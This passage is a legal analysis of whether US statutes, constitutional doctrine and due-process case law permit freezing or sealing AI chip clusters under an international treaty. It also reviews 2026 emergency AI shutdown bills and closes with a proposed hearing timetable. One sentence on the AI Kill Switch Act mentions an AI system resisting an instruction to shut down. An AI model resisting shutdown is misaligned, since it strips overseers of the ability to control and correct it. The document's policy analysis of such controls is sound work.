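Sanctions regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and courts have read the term broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the funds of Global Relief, an American charity, could qualify if it held them for the benefit of foreigners. By similar reasoning, a German company that rents 500 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s might have an interest in those 500, but probably not in the other 9,500. Other states' concern about how the chips run would be diplomatic and not a property right, though a government lawyer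 might argue that the treaty gives those states an interest in every covered cluster.

The threat must also be foreign. A president could point to rival states' AI programmes, or to the risk that foreign spies would steal an American model. According to LawAI, President Biden relied on an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks when he directed the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. That requirement kept closely to the statute's limits because it concerned only foreigners who rented American chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

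IEEPA also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and LawAI considers it unclear whether the exemption covers a trained model's files. If it does, the Treasury could block the chips but could not use IEEPA to stop their owner from sending the model abroad.

The power to confiscate is much narrower than the power to block. The president may take title to property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and then only the property of foreign persons, organisations or countries that he determines had a part in the hostilities or the attack. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion in Iraqi assets. The power could hardly justify removing an American company's chips. A president might instead order the chips removed under IEEPA's power to "direct and compel" transfers,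 which would leave title with the owner, but that power also requires a foreign interest in the property.

### What the tariff ruling means for chips

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is the most recent guide to how broadly courts will read IEEPA. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country.

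The six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's nine verbs each authorise a distinct kind of action and that none of them refers to raising revenue. This part of the ruling does little to weaken the legal case for a chip freeze and may even help it, because the statute contains the words "block", "prohibit" and "use". The U.S. Supreme Court gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, and it declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate importation.

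Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. Quoting Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about steel mills, they warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". They also gave weight to the fact that no previous president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case.

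A nationwide chip freeze would probably count as a major question. The three justices cited an earlier case about a federal ban on evictions, in which nearly $50 billion was at stake. That sum would buy 1.6 million H100s at mid-2025 prices, and American companies almost certainly own more computing capacity than that. No president appears to have used IEEPA to idle a domestic industry, either.

The government would have a partial answer, because a freeze that carried out an international agreement would be closer to the president's own responsibilities than a tax on imports. The three justices rejected an exception for foreign affairs largely because presidents have no peacetime power of their own over tariffs, and they left the question open for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

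That answer would help most with chips in which foreigners have a real stake, where the statute's wording already supports a freeze. The university's fifty H100s would still lack the foreign interest that the statute requires. Even justices who reject the major questions doctrine would have to disregard that requirement to uphold a freeze on every covered cluster.

### Allocation and hoarding under the Defense Production Act

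The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 has no such requirement, so it is the more promising basis for freezing American-owned chips. Section 101 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary to promote the national defence. Congress has widened the definition of national defence several times, and LawAI cites federal guidance that the power can be used against cyberattacks and "catastrophic disasters".

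Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can include a directive, which can require a company to stop using selected materials or facilities or to divert them from one purpose to another. It can also include a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for future government orders. In theory, a president could order every data centre to set aside all of its AI chips, leaving them idle while their owners waited for government orders.

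A chip freeze is much harder to defend as an allocation once the government has to explain its purpose. Allocation means dividing a limited supply among those who need it, but a freeze would give the chips to nobody. If the government reserved 10,000 H100s and never placed an order, a court would probably see the set-aside as a pretext. LawAI discusses a milder scheme, in which officials would allocate chips only to companies that met safety requirements, and calls even that "unprecedentedly aggressive".

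In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a wartime order that barred a Washington fuel-oil dealer from receiving oil for resale because it had broken the rationing rules. The Court reasoned that keeping scarce oil from a dealer who misdirected it was a way of allocating it properly, but agreed that officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish. The government could cite the case to show that allocation may leave one company with nothing, but it would still have to explain how idling the chips made better use of a scarce supply.

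The statute also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit such control to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. That would still leave enough time for the treaty draft's 120-day consolidation.

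The DPA's ban on hoarding, in section 102, is easier to apply but covers fewer cases. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it for resale above the market price. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the DPA to redistribute about 192,000 N95 respirators that FBI agents had found with a suspected hoarder. The ban might cover a warehouse of unopened servers, but it would not cover a data centre that runs its chips day and night. It would be most useful against speculators who bought chips after hearing that removal was coming.

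### Cars in 1942 and masks in 2020

On 1 January 1942, less than a month after Pearl Harbor, the federal Office of Production Management froze sales of new passenger cars, including deliveries to customers who had already signed contracts. Dealers had to hold roughly half a million cars while officials worked out a rationing system, and sales resumed about two months later for doctors, police and other essential users. In May 1941, Congress had authorised the president to allocate scarce materials, in language much like that of the later Defense Production Act.

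This is a close precedent for a standstill order in that the government stopped an entire national market overnight, left the goods where they were and decided afterwards who should get them. But the freeze applied to stock awaiting sale, and people who already had cars could keep driving them. It was meant to save the unsold cars for people whose work the war required.

Under a temporary rule of April 2020, customs officers detained export shipments of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) decided what to do with them. FEMA could let a shipment leave, return it for domestic use or buy it with a priority order, which the seller would have to fill before other orders. The rule required a decision within a reasonable time but set no fixed number of days. FEMA expressly relied on its allocation power, so LawAI is wrong that nobody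 has used that power since the Cold War.

The mask rule is a good model for a hold on chips that ends with a decision. But FEMA held only goods leaving the country, and hospitals could still use the masks they had. Together, the two episodes give the government a fair argument for freezing sales and exports of AI chips if it might want the chips itself. Neither is a precedent for making owners switch off equipment they are already using.

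### Whether the DPA is in force

The allocation power was in force in late November 2026, but only until 11 December. Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that the Act lapsed from October to November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law changed that date to 11 December. The House passed the law by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

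A bill in the House would renew the DPA for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 25 November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed a report that Congress still had to pass full-year spending bills or another stopgap by 11 December. Either could include another short extension of the DPA, as happened in September.

The September law extended the DPA by just 72 days, fewer than the treaty draft's 120, so an order that relied on the DPA could lose its legal basis while the chips were still waiting to be moved. Haynes Boone, a law firm, explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse but can arguably carry out existing ones, because the Act protects contracts and other obligations made before it expired. A freeze order is not a contract, so a chip owner would have a good argument that its duty to comply ended when the Act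 expired.

The power to compel records would lapse as well. Section 705 lets officials demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect premises. Executive Order 14110 relied on it to make AI developers report their large training runs. Some Republican politicians and industry groups objected that the DPA is about production, not restriction, but LawAI finds that argument legally dubious. LawAI does consider the order's demand for continuous reporting unusual, because officials had mostly used section 705 for one-time industry surveys. A single inventory of chips and job logs would be closer to past practice.

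Section 708, which does not expire, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements with the president's approval. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to pause large training runs or to agree on how fast the runs should grow. The largest operators could agree to a standstill this way even during a lapse, but the owners most likely to hide their chips would presumably not sign.

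### Temporary denial orders

Export controls are the quickest way to keep chips from leaving the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary denial order without warning the company if BIS shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order bars the company from taking part in exports that fall under American rules and bars others from exporting to it. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. In April 2022, BIS used one to cut off the Russian airline Aeroflot from American aircraft parts and servicing.

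A chip owner caught arranging a shipment to smugglers would be a good candidate for an order, which would outlast the 120 days by two months. But BIS would have no imminent violation to cite against an owner that had declared its chips honestly.

BIS can reach such owners by letter. On 26 August 2022, according to LawAI, BIS wrote to NVIDIA to require a licence, with immediate effect, for exports of certain chips to China and Russia. It could send similar letters to every owner on the register. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some of these exports. It now reviews applications to export H200 chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed it would deny them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A standstill would require BIS to reverse that change.

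None of this stops an owner from using its chips in the United States. The export-control statute covers "export, reexport, and in-country transfer", and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. A company under a denial order could train a model in Texas, or move its servers from Texas to Ohio, without exporting anything. It could also sell the servers to another American company if it had no reason to think they would go abroad.

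### Section 706 and data centres

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) has the most drastic wording of these laws. In a national emergency, the president may shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices, remove their equipment or put them under government control. If this power covered data centres, it would authorise both the freeze and the removal.

The argument that it does starts from the definition of a device as anything "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Computer chips operate at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation at those frequencies. LawAI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centres used for AI.

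But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951, when officials worried that Soviet bombers might find American cities by following radio signals. The test concerns what the device emits, not what its software can calculate, and a pilot cannot navigate by the faint radiation from a shielded server hall. LawAI suggests that the section might apply to computers running AI systems that can help with navigation, but it doubts that courts would accept this argument and calls such a use "completely unprecedented".

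A separate part of section 706 covers facilities for wire communication, which fits a data centre's internet connections better. The president could perhaps order those connections closed, but only during a state or threat of war. Closing them would cut off customers and remote users, but the chips could still be used to train a model on data already in the building.

### A president without Congress

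If no statute authorised the freeze, the president would have to rely on the Constitution alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952, because a strike threatened weapons production for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's orders must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that neither authorised this one.

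Courts now rely mainly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Truman's order fell into the last category because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

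Congress has never considered a freeze on chips, but it has repeatedly decided how far emergency control of property should go. It limited IEEPA to property with a foreign interest, and it let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. These decisions would probably weaken a president's argument that Congress has been silent on whether he can freeze chips on his own authority. Truman still had the requisition power in 1952, and his lawyers told the Court that the DPA's procedure was too slow and cumbersome. A president today could not say the same, because the power has expired. A court might well conclude that a general freeze conflicts with the limits Congress has set, particularly if it led to removal.

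Signing a treaty would not necessarily fix this. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that if a treaty needs implementing legislation, the president cannot make it binding domestic law on his own. The draft treaty places duties on countries, so it would probably need such legislation before it bound an American data centre. Negotiations would also give Congress months of notice, so the government would struggle to explain why it had no time to legislate.

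The best argument for acting anyway is that even an order the courts eventually struck down might cover almost half of the 120-day interval. Truman's government held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled, despite losing in the trial court along the way. But a trial judge could suspend the order within days, and owners would then get their chips back with a clear idea of what the government intended to do next. A president who expects to need a freeze would do better to ask Congress for a short statute while the treaty is still under negotiation.

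In the meantime, a president could have officials write a standstill clause into new federal contracts, requiring contractors to leave their declared chips in place and accept seals. LawAI expects courts to be lenient about safety conditions in federal contracts, and many large cloud companies sell to the government. But the clause would not bind owners who do no business with the government, and contractors could escape it by giving up that business.

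Existing law is strongest on exports and foreign-owned chips, and weakest on the American-owned chips that make up most of the problem. The entries below are inferences from the statutes' wording and past use.

| Power | Stop use | Stop transfer | Seal in place | Compel records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Yes, where a foreigner has an interest in the chips | Yes, with the same limit | Possibly, as a condition of holding blocked chips | Yes, about the dealings it covers |
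| Defense Production Act, if in force | Doubtful: allocation is meant to direct supplies to a use | Probably, if the government may need the chips | Inspection yes, seals unclear | Yes, under section 705 |
| Export controls, including temporary denial orders | No, for use inside the United States | Exports only | No, except for shipments that officials detain | Yes, about exports |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Very doubtful for data centres | Very doubtful | Very doubtful | No |
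| President acting alone | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

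## What hearing an owner must get, and when

A statute authorising a freeze would still have to give chip owners due process, which normally means notice and a hearing before the government acts. But a company with 10,000 H100s could complete five prohibited training runs during a week's notice. In urgent cases, courts accept a post-deprivation hearing, where the owner can contest an order after it has taken effect. Owners and officials can still argue about what counts as urgent and how soon the hearing must come.

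### A general rule or an order to one owner

Two Colorado tax cases help settle whether an owner gets an individual hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city paved a street and divided the cost among the landowners along it. The Supreme Court held that each owner could dispute the charge in person, with evidence if necessary. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court refused an owner's demand for a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it is impractical to hear everyone a general rule affects, and that those people are protected by their power, however remote, over the people who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* because it concerned a few people whom the city had charged on individual grounds.

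*Bi-Metallic* would apply to a law that froze every covered cluster on the day a treaty took effect, so no owner could demand a hearing on whether 16 H100-equivalents is the right threshold or whether advanced AI is dangerous. *Londoner* would apply to an order against one company that officials suspected of hiding chips. Most freezes would involve both kinds of decision, because Congress would set the threshold and an official would then find that particular chips exceed it. The owner would be entitled to a hearing only on the official's finding.

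The largest operators might object that a rule for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents affects so few companies that it is really an order against each of them. They would probably lose if the rule applied to anyone who passed that threshold. Their argument would be stronger if a president's staff had written the rule over a weekend, because owners have less power over the staff than over Congress.

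The legal test for a freeze determines what an owner can dispute at a hearing. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on a public register of sex offenders wanted a hearing to prove that he was no longer dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the register depended only on a past conviction. If a freeze depended only on the type and number of chips, an owner's good character would be equally irrelevant. If an official first had to find that a cluster was dangerous, every owner could dispute that finding, and hearings would take much longer.

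### The case for freezing first

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health officers demanded that a warehouse company hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten, and obstructed its business when it refused. The company argued there was no emergency because the birds were in cold storage. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy bad food first and face a lawsuit afterwards, in which the officers would have to prove the food had been unfit to eat.

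In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had seized shipments of a vitamin supplement eleven times because they thought the booklet sold with it was misleading. Nobody claimed the supplement was dangerous. The distributor wanted a hearing before officials decided they had probable cause. The Court ruled that a hearing at some stage is enough when only property is at stake, and the distributor would get one when the seizure cases came to trial.

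*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974) is closer to the chip problem. Police in Puerto Rico seized a yacht after finding marijuana on board. The leasing company that owned it knew nothing about the drugs, and learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. The Court allowed the seizure without prior notice because it served an important public purpose, a warning might have led someone to move, hide or destroy the yacht, and government officials made the decision rather than a private party with something to gain.

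In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or the environment. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The Court found this fast enough, though a trial court had found it too slow. The mine stayed in place and its operator kept it, as would happen with chips under a standstill order.

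Together these cases strongly support freezing a large cluster before holding a hearing. Servers are easier to move than a mine, and no later ruling can undo a finished training run. More recent cases also support this. The appeals court that ruled against the Global Relief Foundation in 2002 accepted that the Treasury could block the charity's assets before hearing from it. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whose cars the police had seized were entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime.

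The older cases, however, assumed that an owner could get a remedy later. In the Chicago case, the owner could sue the officers before a jury if they were wrong. If federal officials froze chips by mistake, the owner might have nobody to sue for damages, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes many discretionary decisions and many claims over detained goods. The chip statute would therefore have to create the later hearing itself.

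### The case for notice first, or a very fast hearing

An order can require due process even if it leaves the owner in possession. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing Brian Doehr for assault obtained a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's house, a legal claim that would help him collect if he won. Doehr had no warning, and although he could still live there, the attachment made the house harder to sell or mortgage. The Supreme Court held that even this partial, temporary restriction required a prior hearing, because nobody had alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house or hide his assets. A ban on selling chips would restrict an owner similarly, although in *Doehr* a private opponent had asked for the order.

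The Court was stricter with federal prosecutors in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). They had seized a man's house without notice, more than four years after police found drugs there. Five of the nine justices held that he should have had a hearing first. A house cannot be moved, and the prosecutors could have prevented its sale by filing a notice in the land records, or prevented further crime with a restraining order. To justify acting without notice, the government had to show that these milder measures would not work.

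A chip owner's lawyer could stress that ten thousand H100s fill more than a thousand servers, too many for anyone to carry past a guard unnoticed. If officials mainly fear a training run, they can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can issue it without hearing the owner, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. The owner would still get no warning, but someone outside the agency would have read the evidence.

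*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned the delay between an order taking effect and a ruling on it. New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension because the test gave officials good reason for it. But it held that state law violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

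How soon a hearing must be held depends partly on the grounds officials had for acting. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a suspended banker might wait 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had reviewed the evidence. If officials froze chips on an anonymous tip, there would have been no such review, and the owner should get a decision sooner.

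A hearing is of little use to an owner who doesn't know the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), an American company with Chinese owners had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments (CFIUS) ordered the company to stop construction and stay off the sites, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, but that the government could keep its classified evidence secret.

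*KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) is the case most like a chip freeze. In 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of an Ohio charity while it investigated possible links to Hamas, and it took more than a year to give the charity even a partial explanation. A federal trial judge ruled that the Treasury had denied the charity adequate notice and a meaningful chance to respond. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to a prolonged power-down while officials determined who owned which chips.

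Even the cases that favour owners allow an exception for emergencies, and a cluster that can reach a treaty limit within days should qualify. The emergency would justify freezing the chips without prior notice, but not withholding the reasons from the owner or taking a month to correct a counting error.

### Forty graphics cards

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the test courts use to decide how much procedure an owner should get. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the procedure. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior oral hearing. The Supreme Court held that written submissions were enough, mainly because such decisions usually rest on doctors' reports.

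Take a film studio with forty graphics cards in one room, each rated at 362 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and fitted with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their totals are

40 × 362 ÷ 989 ≈ 14.6 H100-equivalents, and

40 × 48 = 1,920 gigabytes.

The cards are below the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents but above its limit of 1,280 gigabytes, so they form a covered cluster. The studio says it renders cartoons and has never trained a model.

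*What the studio could lose.* Assume each card costs $8,000 and renting a replacement costs $1 an hour. A 30-day power-down would then cost the studio about $29,000, or $960 a day, which is serious for a small studio, though probably not ruinous. A ban on selling or moving the cards for a few days would cost it almost nothing.

A hearing could correct the official's mistakes about the cards. If the official had miscounted and the studio had only 26 cards, their memory would total 1,248 gigabytes and the order would have to end. A 27th card would put the studio over the limit. The hearing could also show that the cards are an older model with 24 gigabytes each, or that half of them are in another building without a fast link to the rest.

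Performance ratings are another likely source of error. Chip makers often advertise a second figure, about twice as high, that applies only when a calculation can skip many zeros. The choice of figure doesn't affect the studio's forty cards, because their memory brings them within the rule anyway. But an official who used the higher figure for a business with 25 of these cards would get 18.3 H100-equivalents instead of 9.2. At 9.2 H100-equivalents and 1,200 gigabytes of memory, that business should not be under a freeze.

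The hearing could not change the memory limit. The studio could carry on under the version of the draft that has no limit, but once Congress had chosen a version, *Bi-Metallic* would prevent the studio from reopening that choice. Showing that it uses the chips to render cartoons would not help the studio either, unless the statute exempted rendering.

The studio could make almost all of its case with datasheets, invoices and network diagrams, so a written objection should be enough in most cases, as in *Mathews*. An official could decide it in an afternoon. An oral hearing makes more sense when the decision depends on whom to believe. For example, if the studio had moved fourteen cards to another office the day before the declaration, officials would want to know why, and the studio's technician should be able to explain in person to whoever decides.

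Giving the studio five days to object before switching anything off would create hardly any risk of a dangerous model. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the forty cards would need about eight days to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft starts to require approval. They would need 80 days to reach the 10^23 limit for older models, and more than two years to reach 10^24.

Hiding the cards would be much quicker. The studio could load fourteen of them into a van that evening, and neither those nor the cards left behind would then exceed the limits. The *Mathews* factors therefore seem to favour letting officials ban transfers without warning, but requiring them to hear the studio before they turn off its cards. The case for a hearing before shutdown is weaker for the owner of 10,000 H100s, because five more days of use would allow four runs at the 10^24 limit.

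### Seals, entry and job logs

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and property can be seized without being taken away. In *Soldal v. Cook County* (1992), deputy sheriffs stood by while a landlord's workers tore a family's mobile home from its foundations and towed it off. The Supreme Court called this a seizure because it meaningfully interfered with the family's possession of its home, even though nobody had searched it. A seal that keeps an owner from switching on its servers would almost certainly count as a seizure for the same reason.

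It is less clear whether a written ban on sales requires a warrant. The judge in *KindHearts* held that blocking the charity's money was a seizure and that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in California also required a warrant to block an American charity's assets. Some courts in Washington, D.C., have rejected Fourth Amendment claims against blocking orders, so the answer may depend on where the owner sues.

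Inspectors will need to enter the building in any case. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. The inspectors do not have to suspect that business of a violation, because a judge can approve an inspection that follows a neutral plan. A register of covered clusters would be a sensible basis for the plan, and judges could issue the warrants before the freeze began. The data-centre operator might let inspectors in without a warrant, but it probably could not consent to a search of a customer's locked cage, since the Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room.

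The leading case on business records also involved hotels. A Los Angeles ordinance required them to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5–4. It held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face punishment for refusing. An administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge, would be enough if the owner could contest it.

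The part of *Patel* most useful for job logs lets an officer guard a hotel's register until the hearing if the officer reasonably suspects that the hotel will tamper with it. A chip order could similarly ban deleting logs at once but give the operator two or three days to contest handing them over. This would preserve the evidence and let customers object to the disclosure of trade secrets.

Government lawyers might try to avoid warrants by arguing that AI computing is a closely regulated industry, where businesses expect inspections. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. Congress could declare that large AI clusters do pose such a risk, and a court might accept this for a frontier laboratory. It would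 be less likely to accept it for an owner who uses forty cards to render cartoons.

### What the 2026 shutdown proposals offer

Several proposals from 2026 would let governments stop dangerous AI systems at short notice. They show how much process their drafters think an AI company should get in an emergency. However, they target models, and sometimes the companies that develop them, rather than chips, so a company that had to suspend one model could use the same chips for another.

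The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the fastest procedure. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system resisting an instruction to shut down. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

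Seven days from order to decision compares well with the wait in *Barry*, but the bill does not entitle the company to the evidence, a hearing or even reasons. It also sets no end date for the order. Companies would presumably ask the appeals court to fill these gaps, but such courts normally work from an agency's written record and do not hear witnesses.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model appeared to present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would first get notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for these steps, the Secretary could skip them, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

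The developer would then have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the application to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and disclose all the information behind the order. As written, this disclosure duty goes further than the one in *Ralls*, which covered only unclassified evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer applied on the first day, the decision would come by about day 31, and the order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings.

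Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, except to argue that the section or the Secretary's powers were unconstitutional. A developer with a simple factual complaint might therefore wait 40 days for an answer from the department that had made the mistake. If the same rules covered chips, that wait might survive a challenge under *Mallen*, but legislators would have no reason to copy it for a dispute about how many cards are in a room.

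One clause in the bill could complicate a chip freeze, and an AI company whose chips were frozen would surely cite it. The clause makes these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground that the work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect". The government could answer that it was carrying out a treaty and had made no finding about that company's model. A later chip statute could prevent the dispute by referring expressly to the clause, which the bill allows.

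Neither bill is law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post. Both were still under consideration in mid-September, when the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

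In September, senators were discussing a separate bill that might let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge such a block in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

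Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model on its own, even if it found an imminent danger, and would have to ask a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. The idea is sound if a judge is available at night, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to issue because it might receive them.

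In August a federal trial judge found the government's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", including a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). An appeals court upheld another designation, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Harris and Cho also describe export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted on 30 June. The controls lasted 18 days, so a company on the FRONTIER Act's timetable might still have been waiting for its hearing when they ended.

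*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report has no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills based on it from 7 December.

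| Proposal | Before the order takes effect | First review by officials | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No notice required | Request within 48 hours, decision within 5 days | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | Request within 10 days, decision within 30 | Mostly closed until a final order |
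| Anthropic's draft | A judge must agree | None needed | Decides first |
| California's report | Immediate effect | Order lifted once the danger passes | Can suspend the order at once |

Only one of the 2026 federal proposals comes close to requiring the removal of chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, under which companies that broke the law could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Because that surrender would be a penalty, an owner who has declared its chips honestly has a stronger claim to a careful hearing than anyone these proposals target.

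### A timetable for a chip freeze

How quickly officials freeze a cluster should depend on what it can do before a hearing is over. About 84 H100s running at half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic can reach the 10^23 limit in 14 days. Officials could restrict the use of larger clusters on the first day and wait a week before restricting smaller ones. The ban on transfers would apply to clusters of every size immediately. No court has approved such a timetable, but each step has some support in the cases.

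| Day | What officials do | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Publish the rule and the objection form; obtain warrants to enter registered sites | Prepare the declaration and list any critical services |
| 0 | Serve the order on site and electronically, with reasons and the classification arithmetic; ban transfers and log deletion; restrict use of clusters above 84 H100-equivalents | Report emergencies and obvious mistakes by telephone |
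| 1 | Answer those calls | Keep a critical service running until the answer comes |
| 2 | Hand over the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest | File a written objection by day 3 |
| 5 | Decide the objection, through an official who did not issue the order | Ask for an oral hearing if facts remain in dispute |
| 7 | Restrict use of smaller clusters, unless an objection is pending | Contest any demand for job logs |
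| 10 | Hold the oral hearing and prove that the chips are covered | Call witnesses and question the inspector |
| 14 | Issue a written decision | Go to court, which can suspend the order |
| 30, 60 and 90 | Renew the order with current reasons, or end it | Apply to have it eased at any time |
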